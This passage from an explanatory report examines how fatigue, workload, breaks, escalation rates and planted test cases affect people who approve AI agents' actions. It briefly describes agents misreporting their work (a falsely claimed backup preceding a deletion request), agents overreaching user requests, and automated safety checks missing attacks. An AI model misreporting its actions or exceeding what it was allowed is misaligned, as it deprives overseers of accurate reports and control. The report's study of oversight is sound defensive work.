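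It is less certain that load was the cause. A blurred image demands more mental effort and also gives people less evidence. Someone who cannot tell whether a shape is a chair or a bottle has good reason to take the suggestion of an AI that is usually right, even if they feel calm. To separate load from lack of evidence, the researchers would have had to show people the same images with and without a competing task.

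### Five digits and false headlines

In *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026) added a competing task and found no detectable effect. They asked 634 people, nearly all students in Chile, to judge whether 32 headlines about COVID-19 were true. Participants had to remember a five-digit number while they judged half of the headlines. For the other half, they repeated the number before they saw the headline.

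People accepted 9.2% of the false headlines while keeping a number in mind and 8.4% without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). They told true headlines from false ones almost equally well in both conditions (d′ = 2.76 with the number and 2.78 without). The confidence interval for the increase, calculated from the reported statistics, runs from about −0.2 to 1.8 percentage points. This interval rules out a large increase on this task, but a rise of 1.8 points would still mean about a fifth more mistakes, because people accepted so few false headlines without the number.

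The memory task did make some difference. Participants recalled 4.2 digits on average under load, compared with 4.9 without it, and took 8.7 seconds per headline instead of 8.0. They may have protected their judgments by taking slightly longer and recalling fewer digits, much as the sleepy students in the life-support simulation neglected a less important task. An overseer who is also dealing with a production system that is about to fail may not be able to neglect that other task.

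The load was also light. Most adults can repeat five digits to themselves while reading a sentence, and Puebla and colleagues concede that the task may not have interfered with deeper evaluation. They also warn that the headlines may have been too easy for load to matter. Most participants were university students who took part in late 2023, after years of public argument about masks and vaccines. Many could have recognised a false claim about vaccines and infertility without having to reason about it.

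An expert who reviews an AI's work often can't rely on recognition. A pharmacist checking an AI's summary of a patient's record has to remember a kidney test result while looking up a dose, then compare both with the summary. A competing task could disrupt any of these steps. Distraction probably does the most harm where people lack firm knowledge, so a null result with familiar headlines is weak evidence about such work. It is still evidence against the broad claim that distraction makes everyone gullible.

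### When a longer explanation lightens the load

An explanation reduces an overseer's work if it takes less time to read than it saves in checking. Suppose a developer needs five minutes to check a script unaided. A note that points to the one line that deletes files takes ten seconds to read and might cut the check to a minute. A 400-word argument that the script is safe takes about 100 seconds to read but doesn't shorten the check, so a proper review takes more than six and a half minutes.

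The developer may read the argument instead of the script. The task then feels easier than it did with no explanation, but only because the developer has skipped the check, so low reported load would be a bad sign here too.

A longer explanation can still help when it brings together information the overseer would otherwise have to find and remember. A paragraph that gives the kidney result, the dose and the relevant limit saves the pharmacist several searches that "dose adjusted for kidney function" would leave them to do. This helps only if the paragraph copies the figures correctly and omits nothing important. The pharmacist has to check the original record to discover a mistake, and the neat layout gives them little reason to check.

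Zhang and colleagues tested whether mental load changes how much explanations help, using heatmaps that highlighted the parts of an image behind the AI's answer. The heatmaps did not significantly affect people's resistance to wrong answers at either level of workload. The comparison was too imprecise to rule out a difference between the two levels, since the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.16 to 1.37. The researchers also point out that a heatmap often highlights a sensible area even when the AI has misidentified what is there, so it can show people where to look but rarely reveals that the AI is wrong.

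A heatmap takes almost no time to take in, so this experiment did not test the mental load of reading. Spillner and colleagues' written arguments took time to read, but participants in that experiment had no second task. It is still unknown whether a competing task makes a fluent wrong argument more persuasive or just leaves people too busy to read it.

### Several agents at once

A developer who runs several AI agents faces all three kinds of load. Each request may be hard to judge, each comes with its own explanation, and the other agents keep working in the meantime. Wu and colleagues' survey is still the best direct evidence, but developers' ratings of how demanding the work is can't show whether they missed more errors, because careful people may feel the most load.

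The flight simulation is most relevant to agents that act without asking. A developer who watches their logs has to notice a bad action in time to stop it, just as the participants had to notice a drifting pointer within ten seconds. If the developer has 20 seconds to stop a harmful action and checks each log in turn for ten seconds, three agents mean a look at each log every 30 seconds and about a 67% chance of looking in time. With six agents, the chance is 33%. A reliable agent also resembles the constant software, which gave people little reason to keep looking.

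Permission prompts wait for an answer, so the developer can't miss one by looking elsewhere. The difficulty is remembering what each agent was doing. Suppose an agent works for eight minutes between requests and a review takes two. One person can then keep up with five agents, because each agent's ten-minute cycle takes two minutes of the person's time. If it takes another minute to recall what the agent was working on, each review takes three minutes out of an eleven-minute cycle, and the person can keep up with only three. Someone who still runs five without making them wait has to fit both the recalling and the checking into two minutes, which halves the time for checking. Mental load has then turned into time pressure, although nobody has set a deadline. (Real requests arrive irregularly, so queues would form even sooner.)

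The prescribing experiment suggests that interruptions do less harm when the screen shows where the person left off. An agent can help by summarising its recent work with each request, which might cut the time spent recalling it from a minute to ten seconds. But the summary is also an explanation, and it can be wrong. If an agent reports that it has backed up a database when the backup failed, its request to delete the original looks sound. A developer overseeing five agents is less likely to remember seeing the error message than a developer overseeing one, and so more likely to judge the request by the agent's own account.

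## Session lengths, breaks and duty limits

Breaks during a session are meant to restore attention, time off between shifts to let people recover from long work, and limits on night duty to protect their sleep. A rule that serves one of these purposes may be useless for another. A ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of work won't do much for a reviewer who has been awake since yesterday morning, and a reviewer who has slept eight hours can still lose attention late in a busy session. Several well-known limits are also more exact than the evidence justifies.

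### Short rests in the laboratory

A rest of less than two minutes can restore attention, but a change of task may not. Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, had 266 students watch small ovals flash on a screen and press a key when one appeared slightly further from the centre than usual. After almost two minutes, some students rested for about as long again, some switched to spotting a letter O among Ds, and the others carried on. Sensitivity, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.915 to 0.931 in students who rested. It fell about equally in those who switched (0.910 to 0.886) and those who carried on (0.908 to 0.883).

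These changes are small, and the task was very different from reading a script, but the results suggest that a reviewer who moves from one agent's log to another's isn't resting. The students who rested also saw a countdown to the end of the break. Helton and Russell think a break of unknown length can become another vigilance task, which would apply to a reviewer who has to listen for alerts during a break.

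The Illinois News Bureau reports an experiment by Alejandro Lleras in which people who took two brief breaks from their main task to respond to digits showed no decline in performance. An interruption did not prevent a decline among Helton and Russell's participants, who were watching for letters, perhaps because the interruption was itself a demanding vigilance task.

It is less clear how long the benefit of a break lasts. In an experiment at the National University of Singapore, 71 people listened for tones that faded at the end, in three 15-minute blocks with breaks of one, five or ten minutes between them. Reactions sped up most after a ten-minute break, but then also slowed faster. On average, people were back to their earlier speed within five to seven minutes, whatever the length of the break. Break length made no difference to the share of tones they caught.

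For air traffic controllers, the review *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* estimates that the benefit of a break lasts longer, about half an hour. It recommends a break after every two hours of continuous work, so by that estimate controllers would spend most of each two-hour stretch without the benefit.

A classroom experiment is relevant here because reviewers of AI explanations also have to understand and remember what they read. *Sustaining student concentration* reports that students who had very short breaks during class scored 65% on quizzes, compared with 56% for those who had none. By the end of the session, the gap had shrunk to 56% against 52%, so the breaks delayed the decline more than they prevented it.

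### Twenty minutes at the X-ray machine

The best-known session limit applies to airport security. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), people who examine X-ray images of cabin baggage should normally stop after 20 minutes and not resume for at least ten. The rule does not require rest, since they can spend that time on another job, such as searching passengers.

The number didn't come from research on X-ray images. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, trace it, on the word of an airport security expert, to vigilance experiments like Mackworth's. Tests on simulated baggage have given it little support:

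- Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) had professional screeners work for an hour, with or without a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. Performance didn't fall in either group, although the screeners without breaks reported more distress.
- Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) gave 72 students ten-minute breaks, five-minute breaks or breaks whenever they wanted one. The three schedules led to similar performance.

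Buser and colleagues ran a four-month trial at an international airport that included the 22 screeners mentioned earlier, whose detection declined only under a high workload. These screeners worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 others worked for about 20 minutes at a time. Software inserted pictures of weapons and other threats into some of the images, so the researchers knew what the screeners should have caught. The long-session group caught 85.5% of the inserted threats and the short-session group caught 85.7%.

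This is good evidence for sessions of about half an hour, but not for a compulsory hour. The long sessions lasted only 35 minutes on average, partly because screeners could stop when they felt tired. Afterwards, screeners said that, on average, screening became difficult after 39 minutes and the ideal session was 32 minutes. Buser and colleagues suggest allowing sessions of 30 to 40 minutes if other airports get similar results.

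How long screeners can work before they miss more threats depends on their workload. Buser and colleagues describe an earlier study by Meuter and Lacherez, in which screeners who examined more than 5.4 images a minute caught 94% of the inserted threats at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30, so the share they missed more than doubled. At lower speeds, the catch rate was stable. Using the same time limit for every workload is therefore too strict on quiet days and may be too lax on busy ones.

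Differences between people are larger still. Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, analysed 642,035 inserted threats shown to 1,482 screeners in sessions of up to 25 minutes. According to their statistical model, a typical screener at the checkpoint catches about 87% of threats. This rate is about 0.3 percentage points lower one standard deviation later in the session, and about 7 points lower for a screener one standard deviation worse than typical. The same screeners caught about one percentage point more in a quiet remote room than at the checkpoint. Within a 20-minute session, an employer would gain far more from choosing and training reviewers well than from cutting five minutes.

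Unlike people who oversee AI, screeners learn at once from the software whether they caught or missed an inserted threat, which may help them stay alert. They also don't receive a fluent argument that the bag is safe.

### Pilots' hours

The rules for airline pilots are mainly about sleep and long hours. For US airlines' passenger flights, *title 14 part 117* of the federal regulations limits the *flight duty period*, the time from reporting for duty until the aircraft parks after the last flight. The table gives some of the limits, in hours, for crews without spare pilots, from eCFR's *Table B to Part 117*. Start times are in the time zone the pilot's body has adjusted to.

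| Start of duty | One flight | Four flights | Seven or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00–03:59 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 05:00–05:59 | 12 | 12 | 10.5 |
| 07:00–11:59 | 14 | 13 | 11.5 |
| 17:00–21:59 | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| 23:00–23:59 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

A pilot who starts at 8 a.m. can therefore be on duty five hours longer than one who starts at 3 a.m. The limits are longer when a flight carries extra pilots and has somewhere for them to sleep. The Code of Federal Regulations' *14 C.F.R. § 117 app Table C to Part 117* allows up to 19 hours for a crew of four with the best class of rest facility and a morning start.

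eCFR's *§ 117.23 Cumulative limitations* limits pilots to 100 hours of flight time in any 28 days and 1,000 hours in any 365 days. Pilots must also have ten hours off before duty, with a chance to sleep for eight of them, and normally can't work more than three nights in a row.

An airline may exceed these limits if the Federal Aviation Administration approves its *fatigue risk management system*. The airline must then train crews about fatigue, collect their reports of it, monitor how tired they are, and show that its own schedule is at least as safe as the standard one. This is a better model for employers of overseers than any particular number of hours. For example, a company could allow 40-minute review sessions as long as its reviewers catch as many planted errors in the last ten minutes as in the first.

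The effect of duty limits on errors is hard to measure because airline accidents are rare. In 2003, before the current American rules took effect, Jeffrey Goode compared accidents with pilots' hours on duty. Pilots who had been on duty for at least 13 hours accounted for about 1% of all duty hours but 5% of the accidents that involved human error. That 5% was only a handful of accidents, and the comparison can't show how many of them a shorter limit would have prevented.

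Airport data provide a better test of night work. *Night work, circadian rhythm, and cognitive performance*, by Riz à Porta, Michel and colleagues, used about four million images from 1,437 screeners to compare night shifts (starting between midnight and 3 a.m.), early-morning shifts (3 to 6 a.m.) and standard morning shifts (6 to 8 a.m.). Screeners caught about 95% of inserted threats, with no significant difference between shifts. False alarms were slightly more common on night shifts (by 0.31 percentage points) and early-morning shifts (by 0.45) than on standard morning shifts.

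These findings suggest that night work doesn't necessarily lower the catch rate. But these screeners rotated out of the X-ray position after about 20 minutes, had some say in their shifts, and had to take 48 hours off after three nights in a row. The findings don't show how well a lone engineer would perform on a single night of emergency cover. The findings also suggest that employers should treat a 4 a.m. start much like a night shift, as the pilots' limits do.

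### Radiologists and content moderators

Findings in radiology differ for long sessions and long shifts. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues favoured long sessions for breast-screening readers, but the radiologists who read body scans overnight made more errors in the second half of an assignment. A hospital could split the night between two people. At best, this would lower the night-time error rate from 3.0% to 2.5%, the rate in the first half. The reduction would probably be smaller, because whoever took the second half would still be working in the early hours.

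Break rules for content moderators have a different purpose, which is to help them recover from disturbing posts. In 2019, Casey Newton reported in The Verge that a contractor in Phoenix gave Facebook's moderators nine minutes of "wellness time" a day for this, on top of their ordinary breaks. Someone who has just watched a killing may well need far more. Because the allowance is meant for distress, it doesn't show how long a person can label posts accurately.

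### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets no session lengths or maximum hours for people who oversee AI. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or have them developed, to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret a system's output, stay aware of automation bias and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric features, two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

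Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

As of December 2026, neither article applies, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect in late July, postponed both. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

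The Article 4 duty to promote AI literacy already applies, though in a weaker form since July. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee a particular level of understanding.

Even after 2027, an employer could train an overseer to recognise automation bias, give them authority to stop the system, and still roster them for an eleventh hour. Awareness of the bias may not be much of a safeguard. In the trial that Sánchez described, serious errors in AI advice still harmed the reasoning of trained physicians.

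The words "necessary support" could reasonably cover enough time and enough colleagues. The European Commission has to issue guidelines on how to apply both articles, and could use them to say so. In the meantime, limits on overseers' hours in the EU come from ordinary labour law. The Working Time Directive generally requires 11 hours' rest in every 24, a break in any working day longer than six hours, and an average week of no more than 48 hours. It makes no distinction between an hour of approving commands and an hour of answering email. (Most developers who approve a coding agent's actions will fall outside Articles 14 and 26 altogether, because the Act doesn't normally class such agents as high-risk.)

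### An example day

Suppose a company runs AI agents around the clock, and a central team approves or rejects the actions that agents can't take on their own. One live queue is open at all times. Two reviewers share it on each shift and swap every half-hour.

| Element | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Session | 30 minutes of live review, or 20 when the queue is busy | Borrowed from airport screening |
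| Number of prompts | Swap early after 50 prompts | A guess, prompted by a test on AI review |
| Break | Ten minutes away from screens after each session | Borrowed from airports and laboratory experiments |
| Rotation | 20 minutes of other work, such as investigating refused actions, but no monitoring | Borrowed from laboratory experiments |
| Shift | Eight hours, starting at 07:00, 15:00 or 23:00 | Borrowed from pilots and airport screening |
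| Nights in a row | No more than three | Borrowed from pilots and airport screening |
| Night break | One half-hour off for a nap | Borrowed from air traffic control |
| Night queue | Only actions that can't wait until morning | A guess |
| Handover | 15 minutes' overlap between shifts | A guess |

No element is labelled "tested on AI review", because no experiment has tried different session lengths or shifts on people who approve AI actions. The limit of 50 prompts comes closest, because Anthropic's testers blocked the dangerous command less often after 50 prompts. But that result came from comparing different people, and nobody tested whether stopping at 50 would help. A reviewer who handled 50 prompts in half an hour would have 36 seconds for each, so a team that often reached the limit would also face time pressure.

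Each reviewer would spend four hours of an eight-hour shift on live review. The other four hours would be split into half-hour blocks, with one for a meal and seven that together provide 70 minutes of rest and 140 minutes of other work. A reviewer who is struggling 25 minutes into a session should be able to swap early, as the screeners in the long airport sessions could.

At a shift change, the outgoing reviewer would go through every open request with the incoming one, including what the agent had already tried and what the team had refused. They should work from the log, not the agent's summary, which could itself be a wrong justification. The review of each open request would then restart from the beginning, so that nobody approves a request because a colleague had nearly finished checking it.

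### What breaks and handovers cost

A manager could object that this schedule takes too many people. Two people on each of three daily shifts, seven days a week, come to 42 shifts, which takes at least nine people working five shifts each. With one reviewer per shift, five people would be enough. The second person does investigations that are needed anyway, but a small company may have no such work to give them.

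Breaks can also do harm if no extra staff cover them. Suppose 12 reviewers handle 480 requests an hour. If all 12 work without a break, each request gets 90 seconds. Under the airport rule of 20 minutes on and ten off, only eight are reviewing at any moment, and each request gets 60 seconds. With 40 minutes on and ten off, each gets 72 seconds. A strict break rule would therefore raise the workload per minute, and a heavy workload made attention decline in the airport studies.

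In a trial published in 2020, Christopher Landrigan and colleagues replaced shifts of 24 hours or more with shifts of up to 16 hours for doctors in training at six American children's intensive care units. The doctors made serious errors more often on the shorter shifts, 97 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79. They also looked after more patients each, an average of 8.8 instead of 6.7, and the difference in errors disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this. Shorter shifts may have made the doctors more alert, but the extra patients would have cancelled out the benefit.

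Handovers also cause mistakes. For example, a reviewer might refuse an agent's request to edit a billing table at 14:50 because the backup has failed. At 15:05, the agent asks the next reviewer for permission to "resume the billing update", which looks routine to someone who missed the refusal. Changing reviewers every half-hour means 48 handovers a day, compared with three if people change only at the end of a shift. If one handover in 200 led to a wrong approval, half-hourly changes would cause one about every four days.

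In the example, the same pair stays with the same agents for a whole shift, which reduces this risk because the person taking over was reviewing those agents half an hour earlier. Longer sessions make more sense when each request depends heavily on what came before, and shorter ones when requests are quick and unrelated.

The team can also let the work wait, which airports and intensive care units mostly cannot do. Passengers have flights to catch and patients can deteriorate, but many agents can sit idle for ten minutes without harming anyone. For those agents, a company with one reviewer can provide a proper break by pausing the queue. Work builds up during the break, so the company also has to slow the agents down, or the reviewer will have to rush afterward.

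## How many decisions to send to a human

An overseer's workload depends largely on the *escalation rate*, the share of an AI system's actions sent to a human for a decision. If each review uses up some attention, a long run of harmless requests may leave the overseer with too little for the dangerous one that follows. Overseers can then catch more errors at a lower escalation rate, as long as the system escalates the right actions, because they can't catch errors they never see.

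### A reviewer with a limited capacity

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, put this idea into a simple model. A reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance that they stop a dangerous action, depends only on how many reviews they have done:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews done − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before they start to tire. If C is 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then drops by two percentage points per review, reaches 0.70 at the 40th and 0.20 at the 65th, then stays there.

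Turan applied the formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, 83 of them labelled dangerous. Software scored the risk of each action and sent those above a threshold to the simulated reviewer. Lowering the threshold raised the escalation rate.

| Capacity (C) | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that got through at that rate | Dangerous actions that got through when everything was escalated |
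|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing fewer actions helps because the reviewer stays more reliable, as a smaller invented case shows. An agent proposes 100 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and software picks out 30 that include 9 of the dangerous ones. With a C of 25, a reviewer who checks only those 30 has an average reliability of 99% and catches 8.9 dangerous actions, compared with 56% and 5.6 for a reviewer who checks all 100.

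The benefit depends entirely on how well the software sorts the actions. If it picked 30 at random, they would include only 3 dangerous ones, and reviewing all 100 would be better. In this model, adding harmless actions would do no damage if the reviewer could take the riskiest ones first. A reviewer can do that with a batch of finished work, but an agent's requests usually arrive as the work goes on.

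Turan states that the fatigue curve is an assumption and that the result follows from it. Real reviewers also start with a much lower catch rate, about 17% in Anthropic's approval-prompt experiment. If the reviewer in the invented case blocks 17% of dangerous actions for the first 50 reviews and 5% after that, they catch 1.5 of the 10 when they see 30 actions and 1.1 when they see all 100. Sending fewer actions still works better, but more than eight dangerous actions get through either way.

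People may also tire much more slowly than the formula implies. The English mammogram readers' odds of finding a cancer were only about 8% lower by the 200th woman, and that decline was uncertain. If an otherwise perfect reviewer lost a tenth of their reliability over 200 reviews, they would catch nearly all 10 dangerous actions by reviewing all 100 actions, so escalating everything would be best. The right escalation rate therefore depends on how quickly reliability falls as reviews add up, which nobody has measured for people who approve agents' actions. The model also leaves out breaks and the sound actions that a reviewer wrongly refuses.

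### Deferring to experts who tire

Turan took the idea of a reviewer who tires from research on *learning to defer*, in which developers train a system to decide whether the AI or a human expert should handle each case. Most of this research assumes the expert is equally accurate all day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its system, FALCON, counts the cases it has sent to the expert and considers the expert's expected fatigue when deciding who should handle the next one.

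The experts were simulated, and their performance improved briefly as they warmed up, then declined. The researchers tested each system on a set of everyday photographs and averaged its accuracy over different ways of dividing the work between AI and human. When the systems had trained on the same fatigue pattern they were tested on, FALCON beat the best alternative by 0.8 points with experts who hardly tired, 3.8 with experts who tired normally and 5.0 with experts who tired fast. This suggests that planning for fatigue helps little unless fatigue is substantial.

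A more realistic test used a published curve in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. FALCON still did best, but the decisions again came from simulated experts, this time classifying images of colon tissue. These experts were as accurate on difficult images as on easy ones. That probably makes the human backup look more useful than it would be in practice, because people and AI systems often struggle with the same cases.

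*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) deals with capacity rather than fatigue. Its system, DeCCaF, estimates how likely each fraud analyst is to be wrong about each case, then assigns cases to minimise the total cost of mistakes without exceeding any analyst's workload limit. With teams of nine simulated analysts, it reduced that cost by 8.4% on average.

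When people can each take only a limited number of cases, it can be wrong to give them the cases they are best at. Suppose Dana is right about 95% of card frauds and 90% of identity frauds, while Eli is right about 85% and 60%. Each can take 50 cases, and there are 50 of each kind. The team gets 77.5 cases right on average if Dana takes the card cases and 87.5 if she takes the identity cases.

In both systems, the expert decides a case instead of the AI. Neither simulation included AI explanations, so the results can help an employer divide up work but can't predict how often people will accept a wrong explanation.

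### Choosing what reaches the reviewer

An automated check can review every action first and pass only some to a human, which saves time and changes how common errors are in the human's queue. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, of which 10 are dangerous. The check blocks 89% of the dangerous ones, the same rate as Anthropic's check, and 5% of the harmless ones, a figure invented for this example. A reviewer who sees only the blocked commands has 58 to read, and 15% of them are dangerous, compared with 1% of all the proposed commands.

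This should help because of the prevalence effect. By the earlier formula for the best criterion, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who thinks both kinds of mistake are equally bad would refuse about 55% of dangerous commands instead of 10%.

But a reviewer who refuses 55% of dangerous commands would approve 4 of the 9 that the check had already stopped. Some blocks should therefore be hard to overrule. In auto mode, Claude Code's automated check is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside address. Anthropic says users who want to do these things have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

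Stakes and reversibility are the most sensible basis for deciding what a human should see. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and having humans review actions that are irreversible, unusual or high in impact, that affect outsiders, or about which the system has low confidence. In the earlier inequality, an easily undone mistake has a small L, so it is seldom worth a check. A company can also make more actions reversible. If an agent's deletions go to a folder that keeps files for 30 days, most of them no longer need approval.

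Developers seem to want something similar. Wu and colleagues asked them what would make them give agents more autonomy, and in more than half of the responses, the developers asked for agents that were bounded, observable or reversible.

It is harder to agree on which actions are risky. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one labeled 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less, but a company that routes actions by risk has to settle such disagreements in advance.

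Letting users write the rules may not solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on an automated review, and a third set a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

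The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11. Yet people with rules blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with about 60% for people who approved each action. Those with rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to decide on most of these actions. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

The groups differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why people with rules were more lenient. Perhaps setting a rule made them feel protected. The rules saved them time on prompts, but they didn't examine the remaining prompts more successfully.

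### One plan instead of many prompts

A tool can also reduce the number of decisions by grouping small actions into one plan. This would work well if people scrutinise plans more closely than single permission requests. Anthropic infers that they do, because its users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single requests.

They may simply have more to disagree with. If a user objects to any given step 3% of the time, and the objections are independent, the chance that they object to something in a plan of 16 steps is

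1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 39%

The difference can arise without extra scrutiny. A plan can also be safe but not what the user wanted. *Let the Agent Do It?*, based on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115, concludes that tools should separate rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach. Refusing a plan also wastes little work, since the agent hasn't carried it out yet, and some users may do it just to ask for a change.

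To settle this, a developer of such a tool could put the same dangerous step in a plan for some users and in a permission prompt for others, then compare how often each group catches it. The developer would also need to know how often users reject sound plans and sound prompts.

Even if plans do get more scrutiny, grouping has drawbacks. One careless approval lets through 16 actions instead of one. A plan is also the agent's own description of what it will do, which may be wrong. The approval should therefore cover only what the person saw. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a strict version, in which the software carries out only the exact action the person approved. A coding agent that departed from its plan would have to ask again.

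The number of steps to group together depends on how often the agent goes wrong. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, had 48 people supervise agents that made mistakes during tasks with many steps. Checkpoints along the way reduced completion time by 13.5% compared with a single confirmation at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The researchers placed the checkpoints with a model that minimises the expected total time. A much simpler version of the trade-off gives the best number of steps between checks as

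k = √(2c / pt)

where c is the time a check takes, p is the chance of an error at each step, and t is the time it takes to redo a step. If a check takes 60 seconds, a step takes 30 seconds to redo and 2% of steps go wrong, the best interval is about 14 steps. If only 0.5% go wrong, it is about 28.

This formula counts only time. It assumes that people can redo the work and that each check finds any error. A payment or a permanent deletion needs its own check just before it happens, wherever it falls in the plan.

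### Caps and second readers

Reid and colleagues recommend capping how many requests each reviewer handles in a given period, with a separate cap for each level of risk. If more requests arrive than the caps allow, the company should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. Without such a rule, the extra requests either wait indefinitely or go through unread.

Adding capacity may help more than adjusting the escalation rate. In Turan's simulation with a C of 25, lowering the rate from 100% to the best rate, 64%, cut the share of dangerous actions that got through from 57% to 42%. Doubling the capacity and again using the best rate cut it to 22%.

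A second person can either share the queue or read the same cases as the first. The table applies Turan's formula to 125 actions, with a C of 25 for each person, under three assumptions: dangerous actions are spread randomly, the two readers' mistakes are independent apart from fatigue, and either reader can stop an action.

| Arrangement | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| One person reviews everything | 52% |
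| Two people review half each | 23% |
| Two people review everything in the same order | 38% |
| Two people review everything in opposite orders | 18% |

If both people read everything in the same order, they tire at the same time and miss more than if they had split the work. If they read in opposite orders, one is fresh when the other is exhausted. The English trial of more than a million mammograms was based on the same reasoning, but reversing the second reader's order made no detectable difference, which is another reason to doubt that the curve describes experts at work. Reading in opposite orders also requires a complete batch, which live approvals don't provide.

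Second readers have other limits. If each reader wrongly refuses 16% of sound actions and either can refuse, the pair refuses 29% of them. Two readers who see the same persuasive justification may also make the same mistake, and a reader who knows a colleague has approved the action may check it less carefully. Even if their mistakes were independent, two readers as good as Anthropic's average tester would together catch only 25% of dangerous commands. It makes most sense to keep second readers for a few decisions with very high stakes, and to have them decide before they see the first reader's answer.

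Another option is to assign a second reader only to reviewers who seem to have stopped objecting. *Habituation at the Gate* recommends a second inspection of long runs of approvals, along with regular rotation of reviewers. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30% in the first half of their reviews to 37% in the second, and they wrote fewer comments as they gained experience. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

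Long runs of approvals are informative only where refusals are common. If a reviewer approves 37% of code submissions, ten approvals in a row would be very surprising. But a reviewer who refuses 3% of permission prompts at random has a 22% chance of approving 50 in a row.

### Planted test cases

Airports deal with this problem by inserting known threats into X-ray images, as in the studies of screeners' sessions. Many countries require this practice, called *threat image projection*, and airports use it to improve detection and to identify screeners who miss too many threats (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

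In AI oversight, planted cases could both give reviewers feedback and make errors less rare. Suppose 1% of an agent's commands are dangerous and the company plants enough dangerous-looking ones to raise the share to 5%. The reviewer described earlier, with a d′ of 2, would then catch 32% of the real errors instead of 10%, and false alarms would rise from about 0.05% to 0.7% of sound commands.

Planted cases work only if they look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that some projected images contain visual flaws or show implausible situations. A screener could learn to spot these flaws and score well without getting better at finding real weapons. Likewise, a planted command such as "delete everything" tests little more than whether the reviewer is paying any attention. To measure how people respond to wrong justifications, a company has to plant plausible mistakes with fluent explanations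 and make sure approving one never runs anything harmful.

Reid and colleagues suggest comparing how many planted errors reviewers catch at their normal workload with how many they catch when they have enough time and resources. A large gap would suggest that the workload is causing them to miss errors, while a low catch rate in both conditions would suggest that they lack skill or information. A company could vary the workload to estimate its reviewers' fatigue curve instead of assuming one.

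A company needs roughly 250 planted cases to estimate a catch rate of about 80% to within five percentage points. One reviewer who sees two a day would need about six months to get through that many, while a team of ten working at the same rate would need less than three weeks. Team results come soon enough to guide the team's workload, but they may not reveal a member who approves everything.

### The case against fewer reviews

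Automated checks also miss some problems. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's check with synthetic attacks, Anthropic strengthened it, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. But on attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, the stronger version missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Reid and colleagues also warn that AI evaluators can make the same mistakes as the systems they judge, so a check built from a language model may share the agent's misunderstandings.

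A blind spot in software can let the same mistake through every time, while people are less consistent. If an agent proposed the same command 20 times and the software missed it each time, independent reviewers who each had a 5% chance of stopping it, like Anthropic's testers, would have about a 65% chance of stopping it at least once. Even such weak human review would be useful if someone then investigated the refusal and corrected the software check.

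A company can keep some of this benefit by sending people a random sample of the actions that its check lets through. The sample can't be tiny, because a mistake that occurs 20 times has a one-in-three chance of appearing in a 2% sample and an 88% chance of appearing in a 10% sample. Reviewers can examine the sample afterwards, so no agent has to wait for an answer, but this is too late to prevent harm from the first few mistakes.

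Reducing the number of reviews may also reduce the workload less than expected. If software handles the easy cases, the human gets only the difficult ones, and 30 of these could be more tiring than 100 routine approvals. Turan's model and FALCON both treat every review as equally tiring. A cap that suited a mix of easy and difficult cases may therefore be too high when only the difficult ones remain.

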